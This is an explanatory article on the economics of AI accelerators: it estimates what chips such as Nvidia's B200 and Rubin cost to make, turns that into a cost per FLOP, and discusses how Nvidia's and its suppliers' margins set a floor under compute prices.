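# Manufacturing cost per FLOP as a floor on the price of AI compute

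## Why would manufacturing cost set a floor under the price of compute?

An AI accelerator is a package of chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models run on. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Companies that train large AI models buy or rent accelerators by the tens of thousands, so accelerator prices make up a good part of the price of computing power for AI, or "compute".

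Those prices are far above what the hardware costs to make. In *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Venkat Somala estimates that the B200, an accelerator from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, costs about $6,400 to produce. Reported selling prices run from $30,000 to $40,000. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicly gave the same range, though he later added, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000-$40,000*, that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. Even at the bottom of the range, a buyer pays nearly five times the production cost.

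If accelerators sold for what their designers pay to have them made, the same work on the same hardware would cost roughly a fifth as much, without any new technology. The resulting price per unit of compute is the *manufacturing-cost floor*. The term implies that prices could fall that far but could not stay much lower, and economists have an old argument for expecting this in a competitive market. To see how far the argument applies to AI hardware, it helps to know what the $6,400 pays for and who receives the rest of the sale price.

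### The parts of an accelerator

The logic dies do the arithmetic. A factory makes many of them at a time on a round silicon wafer, then cuts them apart. The B200 has two, each about 800 square millimetres. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the logic dies, storing data and supplying it fast enough to keep the dies working. Advanced packaging connects the memory to the dies. Most leading accelerators use a version called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. The finished package then goes onto a circuit board with its power supply.

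Very few companies can make these parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, as the supplier of both the logic wafers and the packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Somala estimates that the logic dies, which do the computing, account for only about $900 of the $6,400. The memory costs $2,900 and the packaging $1,100. Another $1,000 or so goes on dies and memory that end up in packages that fail, which leaves around $500 for the board, power delivery, assembly and testing.

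Nvidia designs its chips, writes the software and sells the finished products, but other companies manufacture the hardware. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, it buys wafers from foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, and memory from all three HBM makers. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai and Wistron, assemble and test the final products. Nvidia's manufacturing cost is therefore mostly what it pays these companies, which includes their profits.

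Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, but they still need partners to get the chips made. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Broadcom for Google's TPU, and Marvell and Alchip for Trainium, which Amazon develops at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. So the two companies avoid paying Nvidia's profit on the chip, but they pay some profit to a partner and rely on the same few suppliers of memory and packaging.

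The B200 figures cover only the accelerator module. Epoch AI notes that most Blackwell revenue comes from larger assemblies, such as trays and boards carrying several accelerators, and that Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on those.

### Compute, margin and the cost of a working unit

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed, but people often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike.

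Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU, the generation after Blackwell, at 4 petaFLOP/s (4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) in a common 16-bit number format. At that speed, one GPU would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of the peak, known as utilisation. The listed speed rises to 17.5 petaFLOP/s with less precise 8-bit numbers and to 35 petaFLOP/s in Nvidia's 4-bit training format, so a cost per FLOP means little without its number format.

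Gross margin is the share of the selling price left over after the direct cost of making the product. Writing *m* for the margin,

price = cost / (1 − *m*).

Markup describes the same gap as a share of the cost instead of the price, and equals *m* / (1 − *m*). Here is what the formula gives for an accelerator that costs $6,400 to make:

| Gross margin | Price ÷ cost | Markup | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
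| 0% | 1 | 0% | $6,400 |
| 50% | 2 | 100% | $12,800 |
| 75% | 4 | 300% | $25,600 |
| 80% | 5 | 400% | $32,000 |

At a given manufacturing cost, the higher the margin, the more each point cut from it lowers the price. Cutting the margin from 80% to 75% lowers the price by a fifth, while cutting it from 50% to 45% lowers the price by only 9%. Small differences between estimates of Nvidia's margin therefore imply large differences in how far prices could fall. The B200's margin works out to 79% at a selling price of $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. For the H100, from the generation before Blackwell, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* gave a margin above 85%, which would mean a price more than six and a half times the cost. Across everything it sells, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, or a price of about four times cost.

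The "cost" in all of these should be the cost per good unit. Some chips fail their tests, so revenue from the ones that pass has to cover the cost of making the failures too. If a fraction *y* of units pass (the yield), the cost per good unit is the cost of making one unit divided by *y*.

Failures at the packaging stage cost the most, because nobody can recover the dies and memory from a failed package. A B200 contains about $3,800 of dies and memory. If eight packages in ten work, ten attempts use $38,000 of these parts to produce eight accelerators. That is $4,750 per accelerator, including $950 for the parts lost in failed packages. Somala's central estimate of the loss is close to this, but the uncertainty is wide, from $420 to $1,700 per accelerator.

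### The competitive argument

Adam Smith stated the basic idea in 1776, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*. The price under free competition is the lowest that sellers can take, "not upon every occasion, indeed, but for any considerable time together", whereas a monopolist charges the highest price it can get.

The mechanism is simple undercutting. Suppose an accelerator costs $6,400 to make and sells for $32,000, and that a rival can produce one just as good at the same cost. The rival offers it for $31,000 and wins customers. The first seller cuts its price to get them back, and a third firm sees that there is still plenty of profit to go round and joins in. Each of them gains from another cut as long as the price exceeds marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing one more unit. In the textbook version, OpenStax's *Entry and Exit Decisions in the Long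 Run*, this goes on until the price has come down to the lowest average total cost and firms earn zero profit. (Economists count an ordinary return on the owners' capital as a cost, so "zero profit" is less grim than it sounds.)

Manufacturing cost acts as a floor because the process also runs in reverse. When the price is below cost, firms lose money and some of them leave. This shrinks supply and, as eCampusOntario's *How Entry and Exit Lead to Zero Profits in the Long Run* explains, pushes the price back up. Prices can dip below cost for a while, but sellers will not keep making new accelerators at a loss year after year.

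The textbook's average total cost includes fixed costs. For a chip designer, these include the very large research and engineering cost of each new design, which is the same whether the company sells a thousand units or a million. The $6,400 excludes this spending. Manufacturing cost is closer to average variable cost, the spending that rises with each unit produced. According to OpenStax's *Key Concepts and Summary*, a firm whose price is below average variable cost should stop production at once, while one whose price covers variable cost but not total cost should carry on for now and leave the market in the long run. So even a fiercely competitive accelerator market would probably settle somewhat above the manufacturing-cost floor, because prices must also cover design costs in the long run.

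The argument holds only if rivals can enter the market, supply can expand, and there is enough time for both to happen. The accelerator market meets each condition only partly.

Nvidia names AMD, Intel and Huawei among its competitors, along with cloud companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft that design their own chips. It also expects new entrants, whose products may be cheaper. The difficulty of switching to these rivals is one of the main reasons margins have stayed high.

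Supply is the harder condition to meet at the moment. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, and 97% in the last quarter of the year. In May 2026 it described all three memory makers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. A rival with a good, cheap design cannot undercut Nvidia if it cannot get memory for its accelerators. When the number of accelerators is fixed, sellers have little reason to cut prices because they can already sell everything they make. The price then depends on how much the keenest buyers will pay, and very little on production cost.

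Shortages do end, though. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the same four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC expanded packaging from roughly 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the four companies' share dropped to about 84%. Prices did not collapse, because memory had become the bottleneck by then.

Any one chip may not be on the market long enough for competition to bring its price down to cost. The textbook's "long run" is the time firms take to build or close factories, and accelerator generations turn over quickly by comparison. By the end of 2025, the B200 had already given way to an upgraded version, the B300, which made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales in Epoch AI's figures. By November 2026, Nvidia had also shipped Rubin systems. If margins do fall, they are more likely to fall between generations,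 with each new one launching at a smaller multiple of its cost than the last.

### Progress can repeat, a fall in margin cannot

Compute can get cheaper in two quite different ways, and one formula holds both. The price of one FLOP/s of computing speed is

cost per accelerator / (speed × (1 − *m*)).

Technical progress lowers the ratio of cost to speed. Engineers might double a chip's speed at the same cost, then double it again a few years later. Margin compression, a fall in the seller's gross margin *m* while production cost stays the same, can continue only until *m* reaches zero. It can therefore cut the price by at most a factor of 1 / (1 − *m*), where *m* is the starting margin. From a margin of 80%, that is a factor of five, or about 0.7 of an order of magnitude.

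A fivefold fall in price is still large. If technical progress halved the cost of compute every two years, it would take more than four and a half years to produce the same fall. The two effects also multiply, so fourfold progress and the loss of an entire 80% margin would together make compute twenty times cheaper. A seller could raise its margin again and lose it a second time, but the second fall would only reverse the increase.

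The difference matters to anyone who extends a price trend into the future. If Nvidia's margin on accelerators fell from 80% to 50% over several years, prices would drop by a factor of 2.5 on top of any reduction from better engineering, and the trend over those years would look steep. But further margin cuts could lower prices by at most another factor of two.

### A moving floor

The floor differs between generations of accelerators because each has its own production cost and speed. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, costs about 1.8 times as much to make, so its floor per FLOP is lower only if it is more than 1.8 times as fast.

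One would usually expect the floor to drop from one chip generation to the next, but rising component prices can counteract this. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four big US designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, partly because each new chip carries more of it. The B200 estimate used a memory price of around $15 per gigabyte. In July 2026 TrendForce reported a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that HBM4, the newer type used in Rubin, would reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027.

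A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, which would cost about $4,300 at $15 per gigabyte and about $15,300 at $53, more than twice the production cost of an entire B200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that Nvidia plans to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin GPU. If that price and the $53 memory price both held, memory alone would make up 28% of the selling price, and Nvidia's margin on the chip could not exceed 72%. The gap between price and cost would have narrowed because costs rose, with no saving for buyers.

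## How is the cost of one working accelerator turned into a cost per FLOP?

The cost of one FLOP is the cost of the accelerator divided by the total number of FLOPs it performs before its owner retires it. For the B200, analysts can estimate the cost fairly well. The number of FLOPs is much less certain because it depends on how heavily the owner uses the chip and for how long.

### Where the $6,400 comes from

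Nvidia does not publish what it pays for the parts of a B200, so Epoch AI estimated the cost from press and analyst reports, teardowns and company disclosures. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, the analysts gave each one a plausible range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from every range and adds up the cost of the chip. The totals range from about $5,700 to $7,300, reflecting the combined effect of the uncertain inputs.

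| Component | Central estimate | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 | $17,000 per wafer; 40–70% of dies work |
| Memory | $2,900 | 192 gigabytes at $14–17 each |
| Packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, spread over 4.5–5.0 million units |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 65–95% of packages work |
| Board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | Auxiliary parts added after packaging |

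The figure for the logic dies is easy to reproduce. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 62 dies of 800 square millimetres. If 60% of them work, which Epoch AI considered the most likely yield, the wafer produces 37 good dies at about $460 each, and the two in a B200 cost a little over $900. A 40% yield would raise the cost of the pair by about half, to about $1,370, but would add little to the cost of the whole accelerator.

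Memory is simpler still: 192 gigabytes at $15 comes to $2,880.

Packaging is harder to estimate because nobody outside the industry knows what TSMC charges to package a B200. Epoch AI started from TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging and estimated how much of it came from CoWoS. To find Nvidia's part of that CoWoS revenue, it took Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity, 63–70%, and raised it by up to 30% because Nvidia's packages are large and complex and probably cost more per wafer than other customers'. It then divided the result among the Blackwell units Nvidia was likely to ship, allowing for the B300's more expensive packaging, and got about $1,100 per B200.

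This can be checked roughly against Epoch AI's wider dataset of chip components, which uses a price of $17,000 per wafer for CoWoS-L, the variant that Blackwell needs. The two figures agree if each packaging wafer produces 15 or 16 good packages.

The remaining big uncertainty is the packaging yield. The earlier loss of $950 assumed that 80% of packages pass. With the same $3,800 of dies and memory, the loss per working package would be $200 at a 95% yield and about $2,050 at a 65% yield. Somala's range of $420 to $1,700 for this loss corresponds to yields of roughly 90% and 69%.

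Only the cost of the dies and memory is divided by the packaging yield. TSMC's packaging revenue already covers failed packages, so spreading it over the good ones accounts for the failures, and dividing by the yield as well would count them twice. The cost of the board and power parts isn't divided either, because they are added only after a package has passed its tests.

Nvidia can also lower the floor without changing the chip by improving packaging yield. Somala notes that Blackwell's yields were low early in production and have since improved, though they are probably still lower than those of Hopper, the previous generation. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95–99% for the older process used in Hopper chips. At a 97% packaging yield, a B200 would cost about $5,500 to make, 13% less than at 80%.

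Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the total is about right. The first is that an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James separately put the cost of a B200 at around $6,000 and that of an H100 at $3,100, according to Tom's Hardware. The second is the $1.9 billion that Nvidia wrote off after US export restrictions in April 2025 left it with H20 accelerators it could not sell. Companies record unsold stock at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided the write-off by its own estimate of the H20's production cost. The result was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports of how many H20s the restrictions affected.

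This is good evidence for the method, since the write-off is a real cost figure from the manufacturer. It is weaker evidence for the B200, because the H20 is a Hopper chip that uses the mature packaging process and so reveals little about Blackwell's packaging losses.

### From dollars per chip to dollars per FLOP

The conversion takes one line:

cost per FLOP = cost per accelerator / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds of use).

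Multiplying by utilisation lowers the total FLOP count, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

For the B200, *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the future growth of training compute, gives a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Its estimates of large training runs assume 40% utilisation. A B200 would then average 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Suppose its owner keeps it busy for four years, or about 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds. Over its life it performs

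2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

At the manufacturing-cost floor of $6,400, a dollar buys about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a quintillion (10¹⁸) FLOP costs about 5 cents. At a selling price of $35,000, the middle of the reported range, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a quintillion FLOP costs about 28 cents.

Hardware analysts often quote price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys, rather than FLOP per dollar. For the B200, price-performance is about 3.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar at manufacturing cost and 7.1 × 10¹⁰ at the selling price. Multiplying these figures by utilisation and lifetime gives FLOP per dollar. Here, a four-year lifetime at 40% utilisation is equivalent to 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, at full speed.

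### What a training run costs

*Slowdown After 2028* also describes a training run of a realistic size, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The essay considers the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell accelerators planned for 2026 enough for this run. They were to be installed at a data centre site built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

Each B200 performs 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP over its working life, so a run of that size takes the lifetime output of about 32,000 chips. Those chips cost $0.2 billion to make and $1.1 billion to buy, but the run would take four years on them. To finish in 3.5 months, the duration the essay assumes for large runs, a developer needs about 435,000 chips, which cost $2.8 billion to make and $15 billion to buy.

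| | At cost ($6,400 per chip) | At a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| A quintillion FLOP | 5.1 cents | 28 cents |
| Chip wear for a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run | $0.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Purchase of all 435,000 chips | $2.8 billion | $15 billion |

People call both the $1.1 billion and the $15 billion "the cost of the run". The $1.1 billion is the *amortised* cost, which counts only the part of the chips' lives that the run uses (3.5 months out of 48, or about 7%). The $15 billion is the purchase cost of the cluster. When the run ends, the developer still owns 435,000 accelerators with more than three and a half years of use left, and can train other models or serve customers with them.

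Amortised cost is the better measure of the resources a model consumed, and it is closer to what a developer would pay to rent the same chips. Purchase cost matters for whether anyone can afford the run, since someone has to raise the $15 billion before training starts. *Slowdown After 2028* uses purchase cost because its argument is about when AI companies will run out of money for bigger clusters.

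The purchase cost also depends on how long the run takes. If the developer let the run take seven months instead of 3.5, it would need half as many chips, and the purchase cost would drop to $7.6 billion. The amortised cost would stay at $1.1 billion, because the run would still use the same number of chip-hours.

The calculation above amortises the price of a chip evenly over four years, which understates the cost of using a new one. An accelerator loses value fastest when it is new, because better ones keep coming out. The essay cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys grows 1.39-fold a year. A chip that loses value at that pace is worth 28% less after a year and about 9% less after 3.5 months. On that basis, a run on brand-new chips would cost $1.4 billion at the selling price, about a quarter more than the even spread implies.

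### How much the answer depends on use

The 5-cent figure depends heavily on the lifetime and utilisation of a typical accelerator, which specification sheets don't give. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cents per quintillion FLOP, at cost | At a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit, 40% utilisation, four years) | 5.1 | 28 |
| Two years of use | 10.1 | 55 |
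| Six years of use | 3.4 | 18 |
| 30% utilisation | 6.8 | 37 |
| 50% utilisation | 4.1 | 22 |
| Idle a fifth of the time | 6.3 | 35 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 2.5 | 14 |

Chips stand idle when a machine fails, when engineers restart a run, or when one project has ended and the next is not ready. Utilisation usually describes a chip's speed while a run is under way, so one can account for idle time separately by counting fewer seconds of use. But if someone has measured utilisation over the whole calendar year, the figure already includes idle time, and subtracting it again would overstate the cost per FLOP.

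Errors in the assumed lifetime, utilisation and idle time can compound. A chip used for three years at 30% utilisation, and idle a fifth of the time, has a manufacturing cost of 11 cents per quintillion FLOP. For a chip used for six years at 50%, with no idle time, the cost is less than 3 cents. Varying the production cost across Epoch AI's whole estimated range, from $5,700 to $7,300, only moves the figure between 4.5 and 5.8 cents. Better data on how companies use their chips would therefore narrow the estimate of cost per FLOP more than better data on what the chips cost to make.

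None of this changes how far the price could fall. In every row of the table the price is about 5.5 times the cost, because both columns divide by the same amount of arithmetic and it cancels out:

price per FLOP / cost per FLOP = selling price / manufacturing cost.

The ratio depends only on the two dollar figures on the right, and it is fairly uncertain because they are. A $30,000 price and a $7,300 cost give a ratio of 4.1, while a $40,000 price and a $5,700 cost give 7.0. Estimating how much cheaper compute would become without chip margins requires only those two figures, but estimating how many dollars a particular model would cost also requires lifetimes and utilisation.

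The cancellation assumes that owners would use a $6,400 accelerator in the same way as a $35,000 one, and they might not. At $35,000, it is worth employing engineers to raise utilisation by a few percentage points, and worth keeping old chips running. Both would be less worthwhile at $6,400, and owners would probably replace their hardware sooner. If they kept each B200 for three years instead of four, the cost at the floor would be 6.8 cents per quintillion FLOP, down about fourfold from 28 cents. Each chip would also do less work in total, though owners would presumably replace chips sooner only if newer ones served them better.

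### Number formats

The last row of the table halves the cost of a FLOP on the same chip by using shorter numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one, so the same memory can deliver twice as many per second, and the circuits that multiply them can be much smaller. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. *Slowdown After 2028* applies this rule to the large models of 2024, giving about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or about twice that in 8-bit.

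The rule is only approximate. According to Nvidia's specifications, the Rubin GPU's peak speed rises 4.4-fold from 16 bits to 8 and doubles from 8 bits to 4. A chip's 16-bit speed alone is therefore not enough to calculate its 8-bit cost per FLOP.

The cost per FLOP also depends on which speed from the specification sheet goes into the formula. Nvidia lists two 4-bit speeds for Rubin, 35 petaFLOP/s for training and 50 for inference, which means running a finished model. The inference speed is a "sparse" figure, which applies when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero and the hardware can skip them. Nvidia's training speeds are "dense" figures, which count only the operations the chip carries out. Using the sparse figure for a training run would make the cost per FLOP look 30% too low.

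Cheaper low-precision FLOP do not necessarily make a model cheaper. Training in 8-bit arithmetic saves money if the same number of operations produces an equally good model. Part of the saving disappears if some steps need 16 bits to keep training stable, or if the model needs more operations to make up for rounding errors. Utilisation may also drop, since a chip that calculates faster spends more of its time waiting for data. If an 8-bit run doubles the peak speed but utilisation falls from 40% to 30%, the cost at the floor falls by a third instead of a half, to 3.4 cents per quintillion FLOP.

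Comparisons between runs also have to use the same number format. On a chip that follows the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the throughput, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic uses half as much hardware as one with the same FLOP count in 16-bit.

### Older and newer accelerators

The same formula shows how the floor has changed between chip generations. *Slowdown After 2028* gives the H100 a 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or one petaFLOP/s. Using the Raymond James costs of $3,100 for the H100 and $6,000 for the B200, the manufacturing cost per petaFLOP/s of 16-bit speed is $3,100 for the H100 and $2,400 for the B200. The floor therefore fell by 23%, even though the B200 costs nearly twice as much to make.

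The B300 probably reversed some of that. Epoch AI has not published a total for it alongside the B200 estimate, but its inputs allow a rough one. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of memory, which costs $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte. Adding $900 of logic and dividing by an 80% packaging yield gives $6,525. Packaging, which Epoch AI assumes costs 25–40% more than for the B200, and $500 for other parts bring the total to about $8,500. If the B300 does 16-bit arithmetic no faster than the B200, its floor is about 6.7 cents per quintillion FLOP, a third higher than the B200's. The extra money goes on memory, which lets a chip hold a larger model and may raise its utilisation but does not increase its peak speed.

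Rubin is newer still, and the evidence on its cost is poor. Many published figures are really prices. PC Gamer points out that Morgan Stanley's widely quoted "bill of materials" of $7.8 million for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs is apparently what cloud companies pay, not what Nvidia spends. Using such a figure as the manufacturing cost would remove the gap between cost and price that the calculation is meant to measure.

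Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives one figure that does look like a production cost, $38,902 for a Vera Rubin Superchip, which has two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU. These chips would sell for $115,000 in total at the prices Morgan Stanley expects, which Tom's Hardware reports as $55,000 per GPU and $5,000 per CPU.

The article does not say who made the estimate, though, and its memory costs do not quite add up. It lists $19,355 for the CPU and $4,943 for each GPU, but its memory total includes the $4,943 only once. If that amount covers both GPUs, their memory costs less than $9 per gigabyte, well below what Epoch AI assumes for the older memory in the B200. More likely, the total leaves out the second GPU's memory, since $4,943 for one GPU works out to a plausible $17 per gigabyte.

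Excluding the CPU's memory, the Superchip costs $19,547, or $24,490 if the first figure leaves out the second GPU's memory. Half of that, $9,800 to $12,200, is a rough cost for one Rubin GPU. It is probably somewhat too high, because it includes half the cost of the CPU and shared board.

| Cents per quintillion FLOP | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, at manufacturing cost | 5.1 | 4.9–6.0 |
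| 16-bit, at the selling price | 28 | 27 |
| 8-bit, at manufacturing cost | 2.5 | 1.1–1.4 |

The table assumes 40% utilisation and four years of use throughout. It also assumes that Rubin sells for $55,000 and that the B200 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin's floor is close to the B200's, because Rubin is 1.6 times as fast but costs between 1.5 and 1.9 times as much to make. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast, so its floor is roughly half the B200's.

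Like the 8-bit comparison, Nvidia's projection for a complete training job suggests that Rubin lowers the manufacturing cost of compute. The company expects a Rubin system to train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as a Blackwell system would need. If each Rubin GPU does the work of four Blackwells, the manufacturing cost of the chips used to train a given model would fall by 52–62%. This is a vendor's projection for one favourable type of model, and it presumably relies on low-precision arithmetic, because Rubin's 16-bit speed is far less than four times Blackwell's.

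These results hold only while memory costs about $17 per gigabyte. At the $53 that Bernstein forecasts for 2027, a Rubin GPU would cost over $10,000 more to make, and its 16-bit floor would rise to 10 or 11 cents per quintillion FLOP, about double the B200's.

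## What does the manufacturing cost include, and what does it leave out?

The $6,400 that Nvidia spends to manufacture a B200 includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, but not what Nvidia spends on design, software and sales. Removing the suppliers' profits would put the floor well below $6,400, while adding Nvidia's development costs would raise it above that figure.

### The profits inside the price of parts

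TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박's Korean news report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026), so its customers paid about three times the direct cost of the work. The memory maker Micron had an even higher gross margin of 87% in its latest quarter, June to August, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), so its customers paid nearly eight times the direct cost.

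SK hynix (2026) reported a third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, an operating margin of 80%. Its gross margin must be higher, because operating profit is what remains after research and overheads as well as production costs.

A year earlier these margins were much lower, especially in memory. TSMC (2025) expected a gross margin of 59–61% for the last quarter of 2025. SK hynix (2025) reported an operating margin of 47% for the third quarter, and Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) forecast a gross margin above 50% for the following quarter.

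| Supplier | Late 2025 | Latest quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, gross margin | 59–61% (forecast) | 66.4% |
| Micron, gross margin | above 50% (forecast) | 87% |
| SK hynix, operating margin | 47% | 80% |

Removing suppliers' profits from the prices of parts requires margins from the same period as the prices. Epoch AI's prices for the B200's parts come from the earlier period. At $15 per gigabyte and a 50% margin, HBM costs $7.50 per gigabyte to make. Applying Micron's later 87% margin to the same $15 would imply a production cost of less than $2. That figure would be too low, because Micron's margin rose with memory prices, not through a fourfold drop in production costs.

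These margins are also averages across everything each company sells. Micron makes ordinary memory for phones and computers as well as HBM, and its latest results suggest that HBM is currently less profitable. The company expects the gap to narrow as new HBM contracts take effect at much higher prices, according to 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). TSMC reports one margin for wafers and packaging together, although their margins may differ.

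### The floor without suppliers' margins

To find how far the cost of an accelerator could fall if its suppliers also sold at cost, multiply what Nvidia pays for each part by the share that is not the supplier's gross profit, then add up the results:

deeper floor = sum of [component cost × (1 − supplier's gross margin)].

The table below removes supplier margins from the B200's cost, using 60% for TSMC and 50% for the memory makers. It leaves the $500 for the board, power parts, assembly and testing unchanged, because many companies are involved and there is no single margin to remove.

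| Component | Nvidia pays | Supplier's margin | Supplier's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 | 60% | $360 |
| Memory | $2,900 | 50% | $1,450 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 60% | $440 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 52% (a mix of both) | $480 |
| Board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | not removed | $500 |
| Total | $6,400 | | about $3,200 |

Half of the manufacturing cost is the suppliers' gross profit. The memory margin is the least certain input, and raising it by ten percentage points would lower the total by about $370. Incorrectly combining the 2025 prices with the latest margins for TSMC and Micron would give a total of only $1,700.

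At a selling price of $35,000, Nvidia's gross profit on the chip is $28,600, about nine times what all these suppliers together earn from it. If the suppliers gave up their profits, the buyer's saving would depend on how Nvidia set its price. The price would fall by $3,200, or 9%, if Nvidia kept the same profit in dollars, but it would halve to about $17,600 if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin.

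The calculation goes only one step down the supply chain. For example, TSMC and the memory makers buy lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the $3,200 still includes ASML's profit. One could repeat the calculation for equipment makers and their own suppliers, but the data would soon become too sparse to be useful.

### How much of a supplier's margin could disappear?

No supplier could sell at a zero gross margin for long. Chipmakers spread the cost of a factory over its working life and count each year's share, called depreciation, as part of the direct cost of production. If TSMC had no gross margin, it would therefore still recover what it paid for its existing factories, but it would have nothing left for research, overheads, a return to investors or the extra cost of more advanced factories.

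Research and overheads took up only 7.7 points of TSMC's 66.4% gross margin in the third quarter of 2026, leaving an operating margin of 58.7%. For late 2025, TSMC had forecast that they would take up about ten points. Nvidia pays TSMC about $2,000 for a B200's working dies and packaging, so ten points is about $200.

Factories cost far more. TSMC plans capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's report *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明* (2026). The company earned a gross profit of $31 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $46.7 billion and a 66.4% margin. At that pace, it would earn $124 billion a year, and the planned spending is about half of that. TSMC can pay for some of the spending with money set aside for depreciation, so the share that must come from gross profit is less than half, but still large.

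New processes are also expensive at first. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's gross margin from the previous quarter to growing shipments of chips made on its newest process, 2-nanometre. Profit from mature processes, including the one used to make the B200, helps TSMC cover these early costs.

If suppliers did not pay for factories out of their margins, someone else would have to. Epoch AI mentions reports that large customers offered to finance new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines for them. A customer that did this might get cheaper HBM, but its spending on the production line would still be part of the cost of its accelerators.

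Memory makers' latest margins are much higher than they need to keep producing. Micron's operating margin was 26.1% in the year to August 2025 and 74.6% the following year. Micron was profitable and still developing new memory at the lower margin, so most of the increase probably comes from the memory shortage and could disappear when the shortage ends.

Nobody outside these companies knows what margin they would accept in a competitive market. If it were 30–40% for both foundry and memory work, a B200's parts would cost Nvidia between $4,400 and $5,000, compared with $3,200 at zero margin and $6,400 at 2025 margins. Competition could then remove between two-fifths and two-thirds of the suppliers' gross profit.

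### Design, software and sales

Epoch AI's estimate excludes design costs, software integration, and the networks and buildings around the chips in a data centre.

Jensen Huang said Nvidia had spent about $10 billion developing Blackwell, according to press reports from its launch in 2024. The figure has no breakdown, so it is unclear how much went on the chip rather than on software, networking and systems. Dividing it by the 4.5–5.0 million Blackwell units in Epoch AI's cost model gives $2,000 to $2,200 per accelerator. That is about a third of the entire manufacturing cost, and more than Nvidia pays for the two logic dies.

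The true development cost per unit may be lower. Epoch AI used its unit count to divide up TSMC's packaging revenue, which suggests that the count covers about a year of shipments, and Nvidia has sold Blackwell chips for longer than that. Over ten million units, development would cost $1,000 each. But Nvidia spent the money years before it sold most of the chips, and the return investors expect for the wait raises the cost per unit.

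Nvidia's accounts can be used for a rough check. In the year to January 2024, the company spent about $9 billion on research and development and $17 billion on producing what it sold, or 53 cents of research for every dollar of production. The same ratio would add $3,400 to the cost of a B200. Nvidia's sales have grown greatly since then, so the ratio is probably too high for Blackwell, but this figure does include research on software and on products that never reached the market. Sales and administration cost less than $3 billion that year, so including them would add much less.

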